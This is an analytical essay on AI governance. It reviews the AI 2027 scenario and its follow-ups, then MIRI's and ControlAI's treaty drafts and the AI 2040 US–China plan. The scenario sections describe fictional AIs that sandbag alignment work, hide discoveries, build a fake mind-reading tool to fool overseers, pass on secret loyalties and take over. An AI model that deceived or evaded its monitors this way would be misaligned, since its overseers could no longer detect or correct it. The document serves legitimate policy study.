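The researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company. Their evidence is worrying but inconclusive. When they add random noise to copies of the model, the copies do better at some alignment tasks, as though Agent-4 had been using its intelligence to do them badly. Probes also detect internal activity related to deception and takeover when its work involves neither. But these probes give false positives, and Agent-4 may just be odd. Other researchers and executives point out that DeepCent is only two months behind. The chief executive proposes extra safety training and better monitoring, so that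 work can continue at almost full speed.

The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. If the same ten people vote in both endings, changing two minds is enough to reverse the result. AI 2027 does not break down the votes by company and government. Kokotajlo and his co-writers wrote the race ending first, because they found it most plausible, and then looked for a hopeful alternative from the same starting point. The matching margins are a narrative choice and do not imply that the two outcomes are equally likely.

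The AI Futures Project notes in its summary of the scenario that the company leaders and senior defense officials who decide whether to slow down stand to lose a lot of power if they do. Karnofsky gave his imagined agency the job of judging dangerous projects partly because a company tends to favor its own projects. Adding officials to OpenBrain's management doesn't solve this problem when their main worry is China, because they have nearly the same reason to continue as the company.

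### The race ending

If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. The committee keeps its formal authority, but Agent-5 knows what evidence would make the members stop and makes sure they never see it. For example, it builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts. The tool gives the right answer in every test case, but reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

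In November, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause development. He fears American power, and Chinese researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. Most of the American public favors negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while he is winning, and he agrees with them. The committee has no recorded vote on rejecting the treaty, though it may be the most important decision in the ending.

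Two years later the United States and China do make a deal. They agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, and each side swaps its chips under international monitoring. The monitoring works, but the two AIs that designed the successor are misaligned and built it to serve themselves. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The scenario is a useful warning for anyone planning an inspection agency, since inspectors can confirm which AI is running on a chip without knowing whether that AI is safe.

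### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes to slow down, Agent-4 keeps running at first, but OpenBrain locks the shared memory that lets its half a million copies coordinate, so they have to send one another messages in English. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, giving it five times as much expertise as before.

The researchers take saved versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and earlier, isolate them, and ask each the same detailed questions about its past research. The copies contradict one another because they can't coordinate their answers. With the help of a new lie detector, the team works out that Agent-4 was hiding discoveries it could use to make the next AI share its goals. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but the researchers can see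 any substantial plotting. Safer-1 makes AI research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

By December OpenBrain has lost its lead because of the pause. Aschenbrenner had argued that a country with a two-month lead would not dare to spend months on safety, and in this ending the American government does so only because it has another way to get ahead. The President uses the Defense Production Act to close the AI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Neither Magma nor a neutral agency could have done this. The companies' leaders accept it in return for concessions, including places in the merged project. OpenBrain now has five times as much computing power as DeepCent.

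The extra power allows only one real pause. In April 2028 OpenBrain builds a superintelligence, Safer-4. The company's researchers know that AIs wrote most of the safety case, the argument that the system is safe. Some beg for more time, but OpenBrain carries on because DeepCent is close behind. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned in this ending, partly by luck. Kokotajlo and his co-writers thought the ending made optimistic assumptions about how easy alignment would be.

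### How the committee gains control

Once Safer-4 is aligned, the question is whose orders it follows. The merged company's written instructions for its AIs, the Spec, at first seem to give the last word to company leaders, so in November 2027 the committee changes them. It now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, which makes between ten and twenty members. The new rules are sensible protections against a coup by any one of them:

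- The full committee must approve any change to the Spec.
- A formal order from the committee overrides an order from any individual project leader.
- The AIs should refuse to help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
- Every member can read the logs of every other member's conversations with the models.

The rules also leave control of the world's most powerful technology with at most twenty people, most of them unelected. They do much more to protect committee members from one another than to protect the public. For example, when the company releases a smaller version of Safer-4, it secretly instructs the model to improve public opinion of AI.

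Committee members have reason to be nervous about each other. An executive may think he must act first because the President will soon make the AIs loyal to himself. The President may think the same about an executive. This is inaction risk again, here between members of the same committee.

Committee members who support different candidates in the 2028 election agree to give both parties equal access to the AI, partly out of principle and partly because any of them might go public if the others cheat. The Vice President wins and tells voters that the committee consists of national security experts and technocrats. His opponent had wanted Congress to control the AIs.

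In an appendix, *AI 2027* describes two ways the Oversight Committee's control over the AIs could play out, both of which Kokotajlo and his co-writers thought plausible. In the first, members who want to share power alert Congress or the press, and Congress takes over some of the control. This works only if the committee is divided, because Congress can do little against AIs that all support one side. In the second, members who want to keep power buy off or purge the others and hold it indefinitely. Some might do so out of fear that a superintelligent investigator could uncover their old crimes once they lost control.

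The public's main protection is therefore that committee members may disagree. Disagreement also made the October slowdown possible, so a more united committee would be more dangerous in both of its jobs. Karnofsky's IAIA could also have abused its influence, but it would have monitored other people's AI. This committee owns the only American superintelligence.

### The bodies that could have stopped OpenBrain

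No neutral body with the power to stop a project ever gets involved. Several others come close enough to know or object.

| Body | What it does | Why this is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Show, a week before release, that Agent-3-mini can help amateurs design a bioweapon | OpenBrain releases the model anyway |
| Britain's AI Safety Institute | Has an agreement to see models before deployment | OpenBrain counts only public releases as deployment |
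| Rival American companies | Ask for immediate regulation | They ask too late, and the President supports OpenBrain |
| Congress | Issues subpoenas after the leak | It is too slow, too divided and too far out of the loop |
| Other governments | Hold summits and demand a pause | They have no way to enforce one |

Karnofsky's 2022 plan relied heavily on outside assessments and public statements. Both occur in AI 2027 and fail, which is a reason to doubt that an agency's "informal legitimacy" would have been enough once the leading company had the President's support.

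In the slowdown ending, diplomats do consider a real agency. In December 2027 they discuss an "IAEA for AI" that would monitor alignment and military uses, along with a pause and a joint international project. American and Chinese engineers have already worked on ways to verify a deal, and an appendix covers four of them:

- **Spying.** Each side looks for the other's secret training runs. This is the weakest method because good security can defeat it.
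- **Switching chips off.** Inspectors check that they stay off. This is the most reliable method, but it is very expensive.
- **Monitoring devices.** Tamper-resistant hardware reports what each chip is doing. Each side would help design the devices and supervise their installation.
- **AI lie detectors.** Officials would answer questions about cheating, which politicians may not welcome.

All four leave open the possibility of hidden data centers. AI 2027 treats this as tolerable at first, because a secret site with 5% of the previous computing power could do research only about 5% as fast. The main obstacle in the scenario is political. Neither government wants to seem to give in or fully trusts the technology, so they do nothing. The President later chooses to defeat China instead of compromising. By 2030, a world government calls itself the United Nations but is obviously under American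 control.

### What the forecasters recommended

Kokotajlo and his co-writers did not endorse most of this. They thought the vote to slow down was better than the vote to race, but in a note on *AI 2027* they warned that their policy recommendations would be quite different from either ending. In June 2025 Eli Lifland gave some of those recommendations in the AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027*. He wanted to make it practically impossible for a chief executive or a president to use aligned AI to seize control. Companies would log and monitor all of their queries, and publish the model's Spec and its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. Testers would look for ways to use the model in a coup. Rules like these would have exposed the secret instructions in the scenario's public release.

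Lifland also wanted the United States and China to coordinate so that nobody developed a model without a strong safety case, and to slow down if necessary. Inspectors and verification technology on chips would enforce the deal, so neither country would have to trust the other. In the forecast, governments consider such a deal and reject it. He left detailed advice to governments and companies for the group's next project, which became *AI 2040*.

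### A chief executive's coup and three close rivals

Two follow-ups changed the story's assumptions about who has power. The first was the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, by Alex Kastner, in October 2025. Kastner assumed a chief executive who wants to take over, and left readers to decide how doubtful that assumption is. He noted that the committee in AI 2027's slowdown ending prevents such a coup, because the government partly nationalizes AI before the point of no return and the chief executive becomes one voice among several. He still called that much concentration of power "less-than-desirable".

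The group worries most about a *secret loyalty*, in which someone with enough access orders the company's AIs to make the next generation secretly obedient to him, and each generation passes the loyalty on. Once these AIs run the government and the army, he doesn't need to persuade any generals. The loyalty is much harder to hide if the AIs reason in readable English, so a measure meant to catch misaligned AI also helps catch disloyal people. Putting officials on the oversight committee reduces the danger that the chief executive will do this, but it gives a president the same opportunity.

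In January 2026, AI Futures Project published the second follow-up, Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* By then several American companies seemed to be competing closely for the lead, so Veld gave OpenBrain two strong rivals, only a month behind, and made the government somewhat more competent. He also let Agent-4 fight back.

In AI 2027, Congress requires AI companies to give the Department of Energy their model weights for security testing after an AI's software change kills four hospital patients. When a memo about OpenBrain's model Agent-4 leaks, the President orders Agent-4 and a rival company's model to test each other. The Department of Energy supervises, and its experts conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned. The President has it shut down. A new Oversight Committee then takes charge of the most important decisions, and most of OpenBrain's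 computing power is transferred to the rival.

This comes closest in these stories to the inspections Karnofsky wanted, because officials have legal access to the weights and a second company's AI can check the first. But Agent-4 has tampered with its records, so the human experts find the results ambiguous. It has also helped Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, and it later spreads to computers around the world. The right decision comes weeks too late. Close competition helps the inspectors, but it also makes every company more reluctant to slow down.

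### Is this how a government would behave?

The American government in *AI 2027* is oddly passive for most of 2027. It hears that AI is becoming superhuman, wiretaps engineers and plans airstrikes, but lets OpenBrain judge the safety of its own AI until a newspaper intervenes. One could reasonably expect more resistance from agencies, courts and legislators. Kokotajlo and his co-writers argue in a footnote that Congress and the courts would be too slow, and perhaps too deferential to the President. Veld's more capable government acts earlier and still fails to contain Agent-4, which suggests that competence wouldn't be enough against an AI as capable as he assumed.

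The forced merger also seems too easy, since the five companies accept token payments and file no lawsuits. AI 2027 acknowledges in its footnotes that resistance from chief executives would be a legal and political nightmare, and has the government win their cooperation with seats in the new project. It is plausible that the executives would accept this, but less plausible that their investors would, because the payments would be far below the value of the companies.

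The speed of AI progress may matter more than either point. In the race ending, AI goes from matching the best human programmers to superintelligence in about nine months. AI 2027 allows that this could happen up to five times more slowly, over nearly four years. In that time, Congress could pass laws, voters could choose a new government, and a treaty agency might open an office. The scenario's neglect of formal institutions therefore depends heavily on its forecast of fast progress.

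Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, also published in April 2025, is the best-known rival view. They argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied in July, and in November people from both sides published a joint article on where they agree. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, ordinary regulators will have time to learn, and a small emergency committee would be an unnecessary danger.

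People who reject the AI 2027 forecast can still use its method of writing out a concrete scenario. In October 2025, Joshua Turner and Kokotajlo urged people to test AI policy proposals this way. Karnofsky's agency would benefit from such a test, because the writer would have to name its members and decide what they do when a president ignores them.

### Links to the 2022 nearcast

Before working on AI 2027, Kokotajlo commented on Karnofsky's nearcast, and Lifland co-wrote the reply to it with Charlotte Siegmann. The scenario's slowdown ending is one possible answer to Lifland and Siegmann's question about the case where Magma, Karnofsky's hypothetical AI company, is a government.

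So the later writers left out an international agency despite knowing the idea well, and their diplomats discuss one by name. But commenting on a draft does not mean agreeing with it, and the links don't show that the nearcast shaped the scenario. Kokotajlo was already writing detailed futures, and he published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before Karnofsky invented the IAIA. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired him about a year after that post, and after leaving in 2024 he founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

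The links in AI 2027 are better evidence of the ideas behind its portrayal of governments. They include Aschenbrenner's essays on security and alignment, Hendrycks and colleagues' paper on deterrence, and Forethought's work on Intelsat, all from the more recent debate about national projects.

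## Treaty drafts to stop superintelligence, 2024 to 2026

In *AI 2027*, diplomats discuss an "IAEA for AI", but their governments do nothing. Two nonprofits have worked out in more detail what such an agency would need. ControlAI, a campaign group, published its plan in October 2024, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based in Berkeley, California, published the full text of a draft treaty in 2025. Karnofsky wanted the IAIA to help careful developers reach transformative AI safely, and he left its legal powers open. The agencies in the ControlAI and MIRI plans would have extensive legal powers and use them to stop everyone from building superintelligence, perhaps for decades.

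### ControlAI's 20-year plan

In *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI assumed that AI threatens human extinction and looked for a response that would solve the problem for at least 20 years, without one country imposing it on the rest. The plan has three phases:

- **Phase 0, Safety.** Countries immediately pass laws and set up regulators to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They ban AIs that improve other AIs and AIs that can escape from their computers, and require licenses for models above a certain size.
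- **Phase 1, Stability.** International institutions keep these controls from collapsing when countries compete or somebody breaks the rules. Governments also run a joint research project called GUARD.
- **Phase 2, Flourishing.** Researchers develop a science of measuring intelligence and ways of engineering AI to be safe by design, so that people can eventually build transformative AI that stays under their control.

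ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, had co-written the 2023 proposal for MAGIC, a single consortium with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. In *A Narrow Path*, national regulators do much of the early work. This is quicker than founding a consortium, but it depends on regulators being able to defy their governments. A government that wants its companies to win may pressure its regulator, which would be especially easy in a one-party state such as China. The plan deals with cheating by governments mainly in Phase 1, so the controls could be failing before anyone is responsible for detecting it.

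A similar problem arises in emergencies, when computing providers or AI developers would have to shut down a dangerous model. A commenter on *A Narrow Path* pointed out that they might hesitate because this would be costly for them, and suggested giving the regulator control of the shutdown instead.

### MIRI's four routes

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI's technical governance team compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. They rated each for the danger of losing control of AI, misuse by people such as terrorists, war between great powers, and "lock-in", a lasting bad outcome such as a global dictatorship.

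| Route | What governments do | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Build the means to stop dangerous AI worldwide, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | Race to superintelligence and impose American control | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Leave development mostly to companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
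| Threat of Sabotage | Keep AI weak by threatening one another's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher preferred the Off Switch and Halt because they thought alignment might take decades of research. Developers cannot inspect what goals a system has picked up in training, and a company or country that is racing has no time to find out. Barnett and Scher asked governments to build an *Off Switch*, the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping AI, rather than to stop it immediately. The Off Switch would also be useful to governments that worry more about terrorism than about misaligned AI.

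They thought the other routes depended on too much going right. A national project would have to keep its lead, avoid sabotage, control an intelligence explosion and then turn its advantage into stable control of the world. Light regulation probably couldn't last, because governments will want more control once AI matters to their armies. Threats of sabotage, the idea behind MAIM, work only if security is strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere.

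These objections are sensible, but Barnett and Scher rated the Halt more leniently than its competitors in their table. They listed "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks but did not factor this into its ratings, so they effectively compared a halt that works with national projects that may fail. A halt that only partly worked could involve bombing data centers. They did say that a halt is not a complete strategy, since it only buys time.

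### The draft agreement of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turned the Off Switch into a draft agreement of fifteen articles, to be led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They estimated that if both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, another country might catch up within a couple of years.

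The two governments would form an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and oversee a staff called the Coalition Technical Body. Either government could veto the staff's decisions. Other countries could join the agreement, but would not have a vote on the Council unless it admitted them as members.

**Limits on training.** The rules depend on how much computation goes into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps.

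- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must hand over its code, give supervised access to its data and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- Further training of an existing model is illegal above 10²³.

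The main limit matches the one Hausenloy and colleagues suggested for MAGIC. It is about a third of the computing power the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what AIs can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher compared continuing under this uncertainty to driving toward a cliff edge in fog.

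**Tracking chips.** Members would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a facility declared to the Technical Body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would come near the limit. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Under realistic but optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, whereas 100,000 would reach 10²⁴ in under three hours.

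Members would have 120 days to submit a register of these clusters and would update it at least every 90 days. They would need approval to move chips, and would count broken chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction. The Technical Body would also track new chips from the factory, which is easier because Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. Taiwan would not have to sign, because it could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

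Finding the existing chips would be harder. Scher and colleagues thought intelligence services could probably find clusters of about 10,000 chips, were unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expected real difficulty with clusters under 100. They also estimated that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The treaty text gives members 120 days to declare every covered cluster, but according to an appendix, the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips is expected to go on for up to two years.

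**Checking how people use chips.** Inspectors would work at the declared facilities, using tamper-proof cameras and measuring power, heat and network traffic. They could rerun some of an operator's declared work to check that the results matched, and could require slow cables between chips. With 2025 methods, training a model requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished one does, so slow cables would let people run existing models but not train new ones. If no check was good enough, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

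These measures are meant to catch people making new AIs. Checking that an existing AI isn't doing dangerous research is much harder, and Scher and colleagues mostly set the problem aside because the AIs of August 2025 were not clearly good enough at such research. AIs have improved much since then, so a treaty signed now would probably also need to require monitoring of how people use existing models.

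**Banning research.** Scher and colleagues disliked banning research but thought the agreement would fail without it. The computation needed to train an AI of a given ability has fallen about threefold every year. To keep the same control over what people could build, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit just as fast, to about five chips after one year and less than one after three. After four years the limit would be around the power of a good home computer. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

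The agreement would therefore restrict research into much more capable or efficient general AI, training methods that evade the limits, and better AI chips. Members would have to stop people from conducting, funding, publishing or teaching whatever the Technical Body classed as banned. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. Scher and colleagues estimated that the top AI companies had about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred were critical to the most advanced work, few enough to interview. But a handful of researchers with ordinary computers might develop a completely different kind of AI, and Scher and colleagues admitted that such a small project would be hard to detect.

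**A staged start.** An appendix describes six stages, as a hypothetical path and not a recommendation:

1. The US and Chinese leaders promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips at home.
2. They set up secure channels, notify each other of large training runs and exchange confidential reports every year on their most important AI systems.
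3. They negotiate limits and test the inspection methods.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

Conditions for moving to stage 6 might include a years-long record of success in alignment research, agreement that its methods work, and a globally monitored development project. Scher and colleagues left the details open. But under the Council's rules, both governments would have to consent to relaxing the limits, so either could maintain the halt for as long as the agreement lasted.

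### ISIA, the agency in the annotated treaty

Another version of MIRI's text gives the work to a more conventional agency. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The limits on training and chips are the same, but the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) enforces them through three bodies:

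- **The Conference of the Parties** includes every member state, with one vote each. It meets at least once a year, sets overall policy and the budget, and elects some of the Executive Council.
- **The Executive Council** has 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats, and the Conference elects the other ten for two years. Most decisions need a simple majority and no country has a veto. Appointing or dismissing the agency's head takes two-thirds.
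- **The Technical Secretariat**, under a Director-General, does the daily work of tracking chips, checking their use, policing the research ban and testing models. In an urgent case the Director-General can tighten the limits at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

This is much closer to the IAEA, whose Board also votes by majority, than to the US–China council. Members would pay according to a scale based on the UN's.

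Under Article IX, ISIA could also interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment and whereabouts, and place embedded auditors in high-risk organizations such as former AI companies. Each country would have its own agency to punish violations. A note to the website's page on *Article IX* suggests that members might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The US–China draft is a little milder, since it drops the tracking of researchers' whereabouts and lets their home country oversee interviews.

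### An undeclared chip cluster

Suppose that a member state, Country A, hides 1,000 H100s in a warehouse. ISIA and the other members would deal with it as follows:

1. **The breach.** The cluster is about 60 times the limit, and Country A should have declared it within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. It could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days.
2. **The tip.** A technician reports the warehouse to ISIA, or another country notices how much electricity it uses. Country A may not retaliate against the technician, and the other members must offer the technician asylum or similar protection.
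3. **The question.** Country B formally raises its concern. Country A has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If Country B already has credible evidence, it can ask for an inspection straight away.
4. **The vote.** A short-notice visit, called a *challenge inspection*, needs the votes of eight of the Council's 15 members. Country A can't block it alone, even if it has a permanent seat.
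5. **The inspection.** Country A must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Meanwhile officials from other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both countries must approve the inspectors, so ISIA keeps a list of acceptable ones.
6. **The ruling.** If a majority of the Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make Country A give up the chips, call for sanctions or recommend *Protective Actions*.
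7. **Protective Actions.** These range from cyberattacks to seizing chips and military strikes on the facility. Any member may take them if it has credible evidence that Country A is trying to build superintelligence. The treaty presumes this aim if Country A has trained an AI above the limits without permission.

The procedure is much faster than the IAEA's second case against Iran, in which the Board found a breach in June 2025 but did not report it to the Security Council until September 2026. Even if each side used all the time allowed, inspectors could arrive within about a week, plus the time needed for the vote, and might catch a 1,000-chip cluster before it passed the training limit. They would probably be too late for a 10,000-chip cluster, which could reach the limit in just over a day. ISIA would have to find a site that size before anyone switched it on, though it would also be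 much easier to find.

A larger problem is that Country B needs eight votes to send inspectors but can launch a missile strike without a vote. Outside emergencies it should try sanctions and other pressure first, and it must publish its reasons and stop once the threat has gone. But the Council reviews the attack only afterwards, and members promise not to retaliate against "measured" actions. Scher and colleagues defended similar language in the US–China version by arguing that countries will protect themselves whatever a treaty says, so clear rules should deter cheating and discourage abuse. That is partly reasonable, but in practice only a few countries could use this right, and weaker ones might see it as permission for stronger countries to attack them. Scher and colleagues also cited the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, although inspectors lost access to the bombed sites afterwards.

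In the US–China draft, a challenge inspection needs the consent of both governments, so either can veto an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues partly made up for this by requiring both countries to run their own intelligence efforts and giving them everything the Technical Body learns. If China hid a cluster and refused an inspection, the United States would have to rely on spies and, in the end, on threats, much as it would under MAIM. ISIA's majority vote protects better against cheating by the countries that matter most, which makes those countries less likely to accept it.

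### ISIA compared with the IAIA

ISIA would have by right most of the powers that Karnofsky left uncertain in 2022.

| Power | IAIA | ISIA |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out about projects | Needs permission, unless governments give it legal authority | Members must declare chips and report training runs above 10²² FLOP |
| Entering a site | No set procedure | A majority vote, then access within 24 hours |
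| Deciding what is dangerous | Tests of alignment and capability | Limits on computation, which it revises after testing permitted models |
| Stopping a project | Recommends it, or orders it if its mandate allows | Can pause training that it monitors; members must stop anything above the limits |
| Controlling knowledge | Shares safety methods, with some secrecy | Restricts research and keeps most test results secret |
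| Using force | May call on governments to act | Recommends action, but members may act without it |

The most important difference in the table may be how each agency would decide what is dangerous. IAIA officials would have to judge whether a system was aligned, while ISIA's inspectors would mostly count chips and computing operations. Breaches would be much easier to prove under ISIA's approach, but the agency would stop safe projects along with dangerous ones.

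Under ISIA, a company like Magma could run its existing models and sell narrow applications, but could not build transformative AI, however careful it was. If the treaty worked, Magma would also have little reason to fear that a reckless competitor would build it first. Karnofsky wanted the careful company to use its lead to help make the world safe, but under ISIA that lead would hardly matter.

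### Conceded costs and outside objections

Scher and colleagues admitted that their agreement would forgo useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, give up the American lead in AI and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. To limit leaks, they barred inspectors from removing data from training sites and allowed more automated checks at sensitive ones. They could do little about the other drawbacks, because any effective halt would have some.

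They also conceded that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argued that on the present course perhaps one to ten people would control superintelligence, which would be far more dangerous to freedom. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is near and somebody manages to align it. If it is decades away, people would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a tyranny that might never happen.

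The agreement also compromises by letting members keep their chips. If members destroyed the chips and the factories, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. As drafted, a cheater would still have them. A country that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large clusters, but Scher and colleagues acknowledged that North Korea had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Nobody could easily make the United States or China hand over its chips. Scher and colleagues suggested that the two might install kill switches in each other's clusters, but left this out of the draft.

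Aschenbrenner's objection to early treaties, that a country could cheat in secret and win a decisive advantage, applies fully to these drafts. Scher and colleagues called the incentive to cheat illusory, since a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill the cheaters too. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, likewise argued that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. But this argument persuades only leaders who think they couldn't control it. A government that trusted its own alignment researchers could still think the advantage was worth cheating for, and would have more reason to try if everyone else had stopped.

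Others would accept a weaker treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and recommended a conditional treaty with a compute threshold. Karnofsky had also preferred a conditional rule to a general ban. Letting developers continue if they can show that their work is safe gives them a reason to improve their evidence, but someone has to judge that evidence. MIRI argues that no regulator or international body yet knows how to align advanced AI, so none could be trusted to approve it. People who accept Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology would probably find even a conditional treaty too strict.

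Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but they did not expect this to happen. When they republished it in a conference's proceedings in July 2026, they still wrote in the abstract that the political will did not exist. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in the US Congress two months later, has not become law. In its *Summary* (2026) of the agreement, MIRI replied that political will often appears suddenly, after a crisis or a change in public opinion. Delay makes the technical problem harder, because companies keep making more chips and better algorithms, and existing models become more dangerous to leave running. In the meantime, the United States and China could still begin the early stages by tracking their own chips and warning each other of large training runs, without agreeing on whether superintelligence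 would kill people.

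## The US–China deal in AI 2040, July 2026

MIRI's draft treaty would hold AI near its 2025 level until both governments agreed to let it go further. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposed a deal with similar chip tracking in *AI 2040: Plan A*, but this deal lets the United States and China keep building better AI, under a limit that they raise together. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and the two countries use the extra years to learn how to make it safe.

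Kokotajlo and his five co-writers gave America a better government than they expect it to have. American leaders make only good decisions in the story, while other countries behave as the team thinks they would, and try to cheat when it benefits them. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but was speaking only for himself, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that Kokotajlo wanted the plan to set a minimum standard, so that voters could ask any politician with a different idea where it leads and whether the result is better.

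The team does not expect governments to adopt the plan. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that individual members gave it a 3–15% chance of adoption. The range was 5–20% by late July, when Kokotajlo recorded the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. He also estimated a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments followed the plan. He compared this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thought every alternative was worse.

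Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the advice in AI 2040 as slowing everything down. That is accurate about superintelligence but misleading about the rest of the scenario, in which the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33 and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37.

On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo listed the problems the team wanted to solve, starting with the most important: losing control of AI, concentration of power, a third world war, unemployment, and terrorists with biological weapons. Because concentration of power comes second, the plan includes features that would be odd if misaligned AI were the only worry, above all the requirement to publish AI research.

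### A president's five options

In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. By then AI companies may be spending more on data centers than the United States spends on its military. The candidates argue about five plans, and the winner puts one into effect in 2029. Their first decision is whether to race through an intelligence explosion before China does.

Ryan Greenblatt, a co-writer of AI 2040 and chief scientist at Redwood Research, had used four of the same letters for plans a year earlier. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorted plans by how much political will each needs and how much time for safety work that will could provide.

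| Plan | What the president does in *AI 2040* | Who acts in Greenblatt's version | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Races to superintelligence | A small team inside a company | A little computing power |
| C | Races, but spends some of the American lead on safety | The leading AI company | 2–9 months |
| B | Sabotages rival projects to gain time | The US government | 1–3 years |
| A | Makes a deal with China to slow down | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
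| S | Shuts down advanced AI development | Not included | Not included |

Greenblatt's plans are most useful to people who can't choose among them. A safety researcher can judge how much support there is and prepare accordingly. Magma, which was willing to use its lead for safety but had no government behind it, was roughly in his Plan C. *AI 2040* presents the plans as options for one person, the president, which makes them look more equally available than they are. A president can choose Plan D alone but needs China's consent for Plan A.

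Kokotajlo and his co-writers were sympathetic to Plan S, which is close to MIRI's treaty, but rejected it because they thought a shutdown would be unstable and win too little support. Their own scenario does include a shutdown of about six months in 2029, after which AI development restarts under the new rules.

Nate Soares of MIRI had the opposite worry. He expected people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers and press ahead anyway, according to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. But he thought an attempt at Plan A might produce evidence that persuaded world leaders to switch to Plan S, and he called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen.

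### How the deal works

The United States and China begin by controlling the supply of new chips. As in MIRI's treaty, this is the easier part, because few companies design or make advanced AI chips, and nearly all are in the two countries or in places that one of them strongly influences. The two governments tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and each sends inspectors to check.

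The two governments then look for chips that companies have already sold. Most are in giant data centers that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, so they are hard to hide. Investigators find most of the others through sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. AI 2040 estimates that the governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips this way.

Each country moves its chips into *whitesites*, licensed data centers open to the other side's auditors. Some whitesites train new models and run experiments. Others only run approved models, which makes them much less dangerous. Alexander thought the monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox reported that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and would then add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data center, which is very little compared with what companies already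 spend on chips. The delay matters more than the cost, because a president who waits until the danger is obvious may not have two years.

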